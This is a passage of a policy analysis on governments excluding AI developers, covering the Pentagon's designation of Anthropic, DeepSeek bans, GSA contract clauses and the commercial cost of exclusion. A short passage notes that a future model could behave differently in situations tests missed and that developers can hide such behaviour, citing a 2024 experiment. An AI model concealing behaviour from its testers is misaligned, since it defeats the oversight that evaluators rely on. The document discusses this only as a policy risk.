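Most of this is an argument for buying from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lawfare points out that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

Keeping a developer out of contractors' products is harder. Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules can also keep a barred company out of subcontracts, but the rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products. Some versions of Claude might qualify for that exception, so the Pentagon may have needed a stronger measure. It could have written a requirement into the relevant contracts without calling Anthropic a security risk.

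The technical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. One of the blocked tasks was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On Claude Gov, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection.

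A future version of Claude could still behave differently in a situation that the Pentagon's tests missed, and Anthropic's 2024 experiment shows that developers can hide such behaviour. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models. A company planning secret sabotage would also have little reason to announce its objections beforehand.

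The government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

The Pentagon therefore had a good case for not depending on Claude in combat, but a much weaker one for treating Anthropic as a security threat. Under the majority's definition, however, the distinction made no legal difference.

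### Use limits and safety pledges

Anthropic's two limits restrict what a customer may do with a model, while a safety pledge mainly restricts the developer's own conduct. A developer could keep such a pledge in full and still sell its models for autonomous weapons. Another could refuse all military work while doing no safety testing.

Usage limits and safety pledges overlap in places. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons partly by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, which is a safety judgement. Developers also often carry out a pledge by building restrictions into the model. The D.C. Circuit mentions, for example, that Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

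The Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic over its safeguard against helping to make biological weapons, and neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon could do so. Such a safeguard rarely conflicts with an "all lawful uses" clause, since making a biological weapon is already a crime in the United States. The two could conflict if, for instance, a military laboratory needed help studying a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine and the model refused.

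In that case, the majority's reasoning could apply to a safety pledge. The developer would have designed its model to deny the agency a function it wanted, and the developer's good motive would not matter. If the developer could supply approved laboratories with a version without the restriction, the agency would find it harder to argue that exclusion was the least intrusive option available.

A promise to test models before release is much safer from this reasoning than a promise to withhold or withdraw a dangerous model, because testing takes nothing away from the customer. If the Pentagon depended on a model and the developer withdrew it, government lawyers could argue that the developer had manipulated the product's distribution to deny its use. No court has decided such a case.

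Lin's ruling would give a developer only limited protection. The government is not allowed to punish the developer for publicly defending its pledge, but an agency can still buy from a competitor that has made no pledge.

Hegseth's threat was conditional, which the DeepSeek bans mostly are not. Anthropic could apparently have avoided the exclusion by signing the clause before the deadline. The threat worked like an outsider penalty in reverse, since it penalized keeping a safety limit and left the business to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

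The government later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company from exclusion. A developer that believed this would have less reason to give in. Anthropic did not give in, although it expected the exclusion to cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

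## Do purchasing rules that favour vetted vendors reward safety commitments?

These rules mostly don't reward safety commitments. The rules on who may sell AI to a government cover how suppliers protect data, which country they come from and, in the United States, whether their models are politically neutral. Some also call for information about safety, but no known rule requires developers to make a safety pledge or favours them for keeping one.

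These vetted-vendor rules admit or favour suppliers that pass a stated check. A developer that fails can often fix the problem and apply again, whereas DeepSeek can do little to end most of its bans. So a government that wanted to reward safety through purchasing would do better to start from these rules than from a list of banned companies.

### How a model reaches an American agency

Suppose an American developer wants to sell a new chatbot to the US Department of Labor. It would usually go through five steps:

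1. **Cloud security.** The developer seeks authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. It documents its security measures, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the result.
2. **Listing.** The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts on behalf of other agencies, adds the chatbot to its catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. The developer can also sell through a reseller that is already listed.
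3. **Bid.** The department asks for documents about the model, as White House memoranda require, and compares the offers.
4. **Contract.** The developer accepts the government's terms, which since October 2026 have included a GSA clause on AI.
5. **Use.** If the department wants the chatbot to help decide, for example, who receives a benefit, it must first test the system and assess its likely effects.

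Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026) describes Moderate, the middle FedRAMP level, as the most widely used. It has more than 300 requirements, such as rules on who can log in, how the company encrypts data and what it does after a break-in. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence and does not require the company to find a sponsoring agency first. Developers can also reach agencies through a cloud company that already has authorisation, as Anthropic has done with Amazon and Google.

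These vetting requirements do not cover how a model responds to requests for help with a weapon, so a chatbot with excellent encryption and no safety training could pass.

The government checks country of origin separately. Trade rules generally keep products made in China out of GSA's catalogue, so DeepSeek would have had trouble getting in even without a ban. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed that, for many unclassified contracts worth over $5 million, bidders should disclose foreign owners and other foreign influence. According to Faegre Drinker, the Pentagon estimated that the proposal could affect more than 37,000 businesses.

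GSA also negotiates government-wide prices directly with suppliers in what it calls OneGov agreements. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Elon Musk's xAI offered its chatbot, Grok, for 42 cents in September. Less than three months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, for which xAI apologised.

Most of the large developers with OneGov deals, including xAI, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Perplexity got a deal without having signed them. This is only weak evidence that GSA ignores pledges, because Perplexity builds much of its product on other companies' models. But GSA has not announced that any of these deals required a safety pledge.

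The deals have since become more conventional discounts. In October 2026 GSA gave agencies 40% off usage of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A month earlier, a court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. GSA also signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business that month, a Maryland firm called (US)AI (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

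### The White House memoranda

On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda that replaced the Biden administration's guidance on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and is the source of the testing duty in step 5. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy it.

M-25-22 is mainly about protecting the buyer. Suppliers may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. Agencies should prefer American AI, read licence terms closely and ask suppliers to identify possible biases.

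The memorandum treats facial recognition more strictly. As Crowell & Moring note, it says contracts should require suppliers to submit these systems to NIST for testing where practicable. NIST measures how well the software works, which is different from testing whether a language model could help someone cause a disaster. Still, the rule is a precedent for making an independent technical test part of a purchase. M-25-22 has no similar requirement for language models.

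In December 2025, the budget office added a third memorandum, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), which implements President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI". Language models that agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully and must not favour "ideological dogmas". National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages agencies to follow the requirements there too.

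Agencies must request four things from anyone selling a language model:

- the developer's acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses
- a model card or similar document, which often describes known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers

A developer with a serious safety programme will have plenty to put in the first two documents. But agencies collect them to check for neutrality and truthfulness, so by default the developer gets no extra credit for a model card that includes careful tests for biological risk.

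A footnote allows agencies to use the same documents more broadly to compare bids, provided that they list the relevant criteria when they invite bids. The Department of Labor could therefore announce that it will give points for a published plan to manage severe risks. No agency is known to have done this. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask which outputs the developer's safety filters block, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. A developer that added safeguards to meet European law might have to disclose them. The agency doesn't have to hold this against the developer, but a bidder could reasonably worry that it will, because the question appears in a document about ideological bias. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to drop a similar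 disclosure rule from its proposed contract clause.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA published the first draft of that clause on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the two events. But the draft is dated February, so GSA may have started work on it before the order.

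The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies". The draft would also have prohibited foreign AI, including foreign components inside an American product.

A safety pledge is a discretionary policy because developers make it voluntarily. The draft could therefore have put a developer in breach of contract for keeping its pledge.

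Whether a developer could have kept a safety pledge under GSA's terms would have depended partly on how it implemented the pledge. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal that the model had learned in training could stay. But many safeguards sit outside the weights. Since May 2025, for example, Anthropic has used separate filters on its most capable models to block help with biological and chemical weapons, as its safety policy requires. GSA could therefore have demanded that Anthropic turn those filters off for government users.

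Anthropic could have countered that its filters were no longer discretionary because they were part of a plan it had to follow under SB 53. Since January 2026, this Californian law has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the draft gave GSA's terms priority over any conflicting company policy, and it is unclear who would have won.

The same draft required suppliers to warn the government within seven days if a change weakened a model's "safety guardrails". GSA apparently wanted models to have guardrails, provided they did not stop officials from getting answers.

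After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft of the clause on 17 June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the revision dropped the two provisions most threatening to a safety pledge. The government's licence now covered only the work in the contract and the features the supplier sells commercially. Suppliers had to "maximize" their use of models under American control, but could use some foreign components.

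The neutrality rule became stricter. In March suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to comply, whereas in June they had to ensure that the model complied. Jenner & Block advised contractors to record when a model declined a request relevant to government work, in case an agency later questioned their compliance. But the revision gave suppliers some protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that an agency could charge a supplier for the cost of removing a biased model only if the supplier had received written notice and failed to fix the problem.

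Industry was still unhappy. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the neutrality rule, the possible exclusion of open-source AI and other terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", which means GSA can apply it to contracts before completing a formal rulemaking. The final text drops most of the neutrality rule. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

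Three of the final terms bear on safety:

- The government may test a model for safety, as well as for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".
- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The supplier must still report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens the model's guardrails.

The reporting duty discourages a developer from quietly removing safeguards after it wins a contract, but it does nothing about a developer that had few to begin with. A developer that adds safeguards might even have to file a report, because the duty also covers changes that degrade performance, and a more cautious model may refuse some legitimate requests.

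The testing power could matter more, because developers would have a financial reason to do well if GSA tested models for dangerous capabilities and stopped using those that failed. But GSA has announced no pass mark for safety, and it could use the same power for political purposes. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows what "ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still try to pressure suppliers, but had less room to do so than under the earlier drafts. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’*.

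The GSA clause overrides conflicting company policies, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If the narrower licence from June survived, as seems likely, an ordinary safety limit would not conflict with the clause. An agency could still demand "all lawful uses" in a particular contract, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

GSA also exempted suppliers from having to impose the foreign-control rules on subcontractors for models whose weights, code and training data are all public. The exemption doesn't cover models with public weights but private training data, such as DeepSeek's.

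### Early access to new models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Events that summer made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

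The argument is that a developer will seek permission without a law requiring it if it believes the government can pull its model from the market. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, but a company that has spent heavily on a new model would not want to risk even that. It would also struggle to plan a launch or sign up large customers while officials might still object.

On the other hand, two interventions within a few weeks do not amount to a settled system, and a developer that ignored the framework would break no known rule. The framework also seems to lack some features of ordinary licensing. A drug company, for instance, knows roughly what evidence regulators want, how long they should take and how to appeal. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the AI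 framework works.

Lawfare's description is therefore accurate about the pressure on developers, but developers cannot yet look up what they must do to satisfy the government. No published purchasing rule requires companies to join the framework, and it is unclear whether joining helps them win contracts.

Early access overlaps with safety pledges because some developers have promised to let governments test their models before release. But a company could hand over a model on time without promising to fix any problems the testers find, while another could have strict safety limits and prefer independent testers. The framework would favour the first company unless officials also considered what each developer did with the results.

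### California

On 30 March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend, within 120 days, new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. A company would attest to and explain its policies and safeguards against harms including harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse images, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance.

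This is closer to rewarding a pledge than anything in the federal rules, because the state would ask companies what they promise to do. But the promises concern other harms. The list does not mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, which are the usual subjects of a safety pledge. The order called only for recommendations, so it did not by itself exclude anyone.

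Newsom also told the state's information security chief to review federal supply chain risk findings against AI companies. If a finding seems unjustified, California can keep buying from the company. A developer that loses federal business because of its safety limits might therefore keep selling to the state, although California's government buys much less than the federal government.

SB 53 already requires large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks. But California enforces that law with fines, and a developer that breaches it does not automatically lose its state contracts.

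### South Korea, the EU and Australia

South Korea has the clearest purchasing reward for safety work. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, public bodies that want to use "high-impact" AI must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on people's rights. High-impact AI includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and lending. The act gives a similar preference to products certified for safety and reliability.

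The Korean rule is a good model for an incentive because a supplier of any nationality can earn this preference by doing something specific. But the rule rewards passing a check on a particular product, and a developer could pass without having a plan for what to do if its next model turned out to be dangerous. The act also leaves public bodies some discretion, because it gives a product priority without excluding its competitors.

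In the EU, public buyers can use model contract clauses that the European Commission's network of public purchasers updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under it, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. A lighter version covers other AI. Both are optional, and neither requires the supplier to say whether the developer has signed a safety pledge.

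The EU gives developers that make safety commitments a small advantage in regulation rather than in purchasing. Developers of the most capable models can sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, and the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories when it checks whether they comply with the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the law, and can expect more questions. A French ministry may buy from a developer whether or not it has signed.

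Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes optional clauses that cover, for example, whether a supplier discloses its use of AI, what records it keeps and how it protects government data.

These countries also have limited power over developers in other ways. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines AI rules in places that host no leading developer. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their general-purpose models. Purchasing conditions might be easier to adopt than such a law, since a government can choose its suppliers without regulating a foreign company.

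### Does a pledge help a bidder?

The last column of the table shows whether a developer that makes or keeps a safety pledge gains anything under each rule.

| Rule | What it checks | Does a safety pledge count for or against the bidder? |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Data security | Neither |
| GSA catalogue and OneGov deals | Price, the supplier's record and country of origin | Neither |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Use of data, American origin, licence terms and bias | Neither |
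| M-26-04, December 2025 | Truthfulness and political neutrality | Neither, unless an agency adds safety to its criteria |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | Permitted uses, American origin, neutrality and data security | Potentially against, if the pledge made the system refuse a lawful request |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Data security, foreign control and accuracy, with optional safety tests | Neither, but the supplier must report weakened guardrails |
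| Early-access framework, June 2026 | Unpublished; developers provide models before release | Unknown |
| California's planned certifications | Policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights | For, but only if the pledge covers those subjects |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assessment or certification of high-impact AI | Neither, but a completed assessment counts in favour |
| EU model clauses | Risk management, oversight, accuracy and security of a particular system | Neither |

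No known rule or bill, in the United States or elsewhere, makes a safety pledge a condition of selling AI to a government. One American bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, came fairly close to the subject. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced it in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. It would have required federal AI contracts to include terms on safety, civil rights and the reporting of harmful incidents. Those terms would have bound suppliers through each contract, regardless of what they had promised about their other models.

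Purchasing rules probably neglect safety pledges because agencies write the rules to protect themselves. The harms that pledges address, such as those from jailbreaks, would fall mostly on people outside the agency, so purchasing officers have no particular reason to ask whether a developer has made a pledge.

Purchasing agencies may also be poorly placed to judge whether a developer would keep its safety commitments. A model card can show that a developer ran tests, but not whether it would have delayed the model after a bad result. An agency that gave points for publishing a pledge would mostly reward good writing, unless someone with access to the developer's records could check whether the developer had kept the pledge.

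## How much does exclusion cost a developer?

Losing a government as a customer usually costs an AI developer very little. Losing private customers who follow the government's lead could cost far more, but Anthropic's revenue has kept growing quickly since its exclusion. DeepSeek lost most of its daily users in South Korea in early 2025, though the steepest fall came before the government acted.

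An exclusion can hurt a developer in four ways. Agencies stop buying its products. Contractors may have to stop too, if the exclusion extends to them. Private customers may decide that a product the government rejects is too risky. Investors may think less of the company, which makes it harder to raise money.

### Sales to agencies and contractors

DeepSeek had little government revenue to lose outside China, because the bans mostly removed a free app from officials' devices. Its whole hosted business was also small. In March 2025 the company published usage figures for a single day. If every user had paid R1's full price, that day's use would have earned DeepSeek about $562,000, or about $205 million a year at the same rate. DeepSeek said its real income was much lower, since the app and website were free.

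Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, equal to about 0.15% of the $17 billion in revenue the company reported for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing of 2 November. Civilian agencies were paying even less under Anthropic's $1 offer. The company mainly lost the chance to sell to them at full price later, and by October 2026 a new discount deal with GSA had restored part of that chance.

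Losing business from contractors was a bigger worry. In March 2026 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the California court that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected revenue from Pentagon-related work were at risk that year. Some defence companies moved their staff off Claude within days of Hegseth's announcement. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon, which the government later conceded was allowed.

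### Anthropic's private customers

Rao also warned that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them. Another executive told the court that one partner had already switched to a rival's model, ending expected business worth more than $100 million. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million had also run into trouble.

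Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly anyway. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. The growth rates in the filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the exclusion.

This does not prove the forecast wrong. Rao was describing what might happen if the government's measures stayed in force, and Judge Lin suspended most of them within a month. Anthropic might also have grown even faster without the dispute. According to the filing, an operating loss was mainly due to expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that the company was short of computing power. If so, other customers may have quickly taken up the capacity freed by those who left.

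If the exclusion cost Anthropic $3 billion in 2026, the loss would equal about 9% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The same loss would have been about a fifth of the company's annualised revenue in February, which was $14 billion.

The dispute also brought in customers. Within two days of Trump's order, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. In South Korea, the Claude app's monthly users rose from about 140,000 in October 2025 to 2.1 million a year later (최, 2026, *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑*). Another research firm estimated 4.04 million for September 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026, *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개*). Both firms estimate from samples of phone users, so the exact number is uncertain. Better models probably explain most of the growth, but Korean consumers evidently did not take the Pentagon's label as a reason to avoid Claude.

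The reason for an exclusion probably affects how private customers respond. If a government excludes a chatbot because it leaks data, a bank has the same reason to avoid it. But a bank has no such reason to care whether a developer permits autonomous weapons, unless it fears that the government will punish the developer's customers.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea is the nearest thing to an experiment, because DeepSeek suspended downloads there from mid-February to late April 2025. About 1.2 million Koreans used the app on their phones in the fourth week of January, making it second only to ChatGPT (Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*).

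The table uses daily estimates from Mobile Index, a Korean app-tracking service. The figures for 28 January and 4 February come from The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet*, and those for the two days after the peak come from Bloomingbit.

| Date in 2025 | DeepSeek users | New DeepSeek installs | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
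| 28 January | 191,556 | 171,257 | 605,574 |
| 29 January | 132,781 | – | – |
| 30 January | 96,751 | – | – |
| 4 February | 74,688 | 20,452 | 739,957 |

DeepSeek lost half its daily users in two days. About four-fifths of the decline shown in the table came before Korea's privacy regulator sent its first questions on 31 January. The ministries did not block the app until February.

The Asia Business Daily attributes the decline to warnings from government bodies and companies. Security worries may well have put some people off, since foreign governments were already acting. But 28 to 30 January was the Lunar New Year holiday, when many Koreans had time to try an app that was in the news, and some of them would have lost interest even without the warnings.

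The suspension itself probably did DeepSeek little harm. If 20,452 people a day had kept installing the app, DeepSeek would have lost about 1.5 million installs over the 72 days. The real number is likely much lower, because installs had already fallen by 88% in a week.

DeepSeek would have lost little revenue even in an extreme case. It had up to 97 million weekly users at its early peak, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*, so Koreans made up little more than 1% of them. If all the Korean users had left for 72 days, and all would otherwise have paid full price, DeepSeek would have lost about $500,000. In fact, the app was free and existing users could keep using it.

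It is also unclear how much ChatGPT gained. The Asia Business Daily article *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* says ChatGPT's growth accelerated after the suspension, with daily users rising from 760,766 on 16 February to 855,979 on 18 February. But 16 February was a Sunday and 18 February a Tuesday, so some of the increase may just reflect people going back to work. ChatGPT's daily users rose 16% in the two weeks from Tuesday 4 February to 18 February, compared with 22% in the week before 4 February.

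DeepSeek's phone app never regained its early popularity in South Korea. In September 2026, 17 months after downloads resumed, it was not among the ten most used AI apps in ZDNet Korea's ranking, where the tenth had 320,000 monthly users. The ranking leaves out people who use chatbots only on a computer.

### What the bans did not cause

DeepSeek's downloads also fell in China, where the government was encouraging officials to use it. The monthly average dropped by more than 72% after the first quarter of 2025, from about 81 million. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* links the drop to complaints about quality and delays in releasing the next model. The number of users fell by only 9% in the second quarter, as people turned to rivals such as ByteDance's Doubao (KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China*, 2025). So a large drop in downloads after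 a famous launch is weak evidence that a ban worked.

Comparable daily figures do not seem to exist for Italy, Australia or Taiwan. DeepSeek removed its own app from Italian app stores, so at least some of the loss of new users there was the company's choice. The Australian and Taiwanese measures never applied to most of the public.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in each country, using data from Microsoft's own products. The share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low across North America and Europe. Use was also minimal in South Korea and Israel, which Microsoft attributes to established alternatives that already met local needs.

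This explains the pattern better than the bans do. DeepSeek did well where American services were restricted or people could not easily pay for them. It was also a default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Countries that banned it from official devices tended to be rich, and people there could already use ChatGPT. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but it had no obvious reason to play down the effect of the bans.

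Some companies did impose bans like those of governments. Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app in 2025, which deprived DeepSeek of some potential users. At the same time, Microsoft was helping DeepSeek's R1 model spread by selling access to it on its cloud service.

### Kaspersky and Huawei

Kaspersky's case shows that losing private customers can cost a company far more than losing government sales. When DHS ordered agencies to remove its software in 2017, the company said federal licences were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of its American subsidiary's annual sales. The electronics chain Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky products days before the order.

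Kaspersky's North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and another 25% in 2018. If American sales were about $180 million, as the 0.03% figure implies, the 2017 fall alone cost the company roughly $14 million, more than 250 times the value of the federal licences. But in October 2017 newspapers also reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find secret American files, and those reports would have scared off customers even without the ban.

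Kaspersky still grew, because it sold more elsewhere. Worldwide revenue rose by 8% in 2017, to $698 million, and by 4% in 2018. In 2024 the United States also banned sales to private customers. Kaspersky closed its American business, yet reported record worldwide revenue of $822 million that year.

Huawei's revenue also kept rising after Congress restricted federal purchases of its equipment in August 2018, by 19% in 2019 and 4% in 2020. It then fell by 29% in 2021. By then, American export rules had cut Huawei off from the advanced chips it needed for its phones, and it had sold its Honor phone brand. The export rules did far more damage than the purchasing ban because Huawei could replace American customers more easily than it could replace the chips.

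### Investors

Investors can react strongly to a government label even when the company sells almost nothing to that government. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, the games and messaging company, to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing restricts Pentagon purchases but did not stop anyone from owning Tencent's shares. The shares fell about 7% in a day but had more than recovered by the end of February.

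Neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic had listed shares when governments excluded them, so there is no share price to check. DeepSeek relied on money from its founder's hedge fund, which made it less vulnerable to outside investors losing confidence. Investors remained interested in Anthropic, and by July 2026 people were trading futures tied to its expected stock market listing. Taboga uses these futures to study the market's response to the AI model Kimi K3. They fell by 1.8% when Kimi K3 came out, but they are thinly traded and don't show what Anthropic would have been worth without the Pentagon dispute.

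### Why open weights weaken the penalty

An exclusion can take away a developer's sales, but an open-weight model can spread without being sold. When a company downloads DeepSeek's R1 and runs it on its own machines, DeepSeek earns nothing, so it loses no revenue if a government makes the company stop. An American cloud company that sells access to R1 would lose revenue, even though it had no part in making the model.

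Publishing the weights also limits what DeepSeek can charge for its own service. It launched R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. Taboga points out that because anyone could run R1, the price of using it depended on the cost of renting chips rather than on a single seller. DeepSeek therefore had less profit at stake on each customer than a closed developer with similar sales would have.

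Usage data tend to understate how widely a model is used. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) ranked DeepSeek's website among the five most visited AI tools in April 2025, with a third of its users in East Asia. But the paper's web-traffic data do not count companies that run the model themselves or developers who reach it through another program.

Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 on OpenRouter, a company that passes software developers' requests to many different models. Its customers may be unusually willing to switch models to save money, so the share elsewhere could be much lower. Taboga finds that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply over the 18 months after R1's release, up to July 2026, while use of closed models also grew. The bans on DeepSeek did not stop Chinese models from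 spreading, though nobody knows how much faster they would have spread without the bans.

Exclusion can still hurt an open developer, because many customers will pay for reliable service, support and a supplier they trust even when the weights are free. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted one. An exclusion damages this paid business, since a company that trusts the model may not trust the developer to host it. An open developer that depended on selling hosted services to American or European companies would lose more from exclusion than DeepSeek has.

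### What users lose: Italy's ChatGPT block

Exclusions also harm governments, because their staff lose a tool they may find useful. The best evidence on such losses comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in April 2023. Economists used public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to compare the work of Italian programmers with that of programmers in nearby countries. If the Italians' output changed when the others' did not, the block was a likely cause.

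*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release finished software in the first two working days after the ban, but their output then recovered. Other Italian users showed no clear change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It examined over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the block with four days after it. It found no significant effect on overall output. Italians resolved roughly a third fewer reported problems in their code. But people with newer accounts, whom the authors treated as less experienced, produced slightly more, and project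 owners accepted more of their changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, following 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%. Unlike in the 2024 study, beginners gained the most coding output from having ChatGPT.

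The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a lasting exclusion, because four days is too short to see how people adapt. But only one country had the block, so some other event in Italy that month could have affected the results. Today's models can also do far more programming than ChatGPT could in 2023, so losing all of them would disrupt programmers' work much more.

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52.2 points on a scale where 100 is the highest level in the period. Use of Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way of browsing anonymously, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so they could not tell how many of those searches led to restored access. Many employers forbid these tools on work devices,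 which makes a block easier to enforce in an office than at home.

### What exclusion costs the government

An agency that bans one chatbot can normally use another, so the Italian figures overstate its likely loss. A department with 1,000 programmers who each cost $150,000 a year would lose work worth $9.6 million a year if their output fell by 6.4%. If it switched to an equally good model instead, its main cost would be the changeover.

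Switching from DeepSeek is easy when officials only have to delete its app. Replacing a model is harder when it is part of other software, because engineers have to find every use of it, adapt their instructions to the new model and test the results. A replacement for Claude on Top Secret work may also need vetting, which took Anthropic 18 months. The Pentagon has not published what removing Claude cost.

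Replacing an AI model should cost far less than replacing physical equipment, because it requires no new equipment such as radio masts. After the United States ordered small telephone companies that receive federal subsidies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, regulators estimated the cost at $4.98 billion. Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion and did not authorise the rest until December 2024.

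How much quality a government loses by excluding a model depends on how good that model is compared with the alternatives. A government that bans DeepSeek gives up a cheap model, but American developers offer stronger ones. Excluding Anthropic removes one of the few leading developers and gives the others less reason to offer low prices. The government also loses more whenever the excluded developer releases a better model, as the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests.

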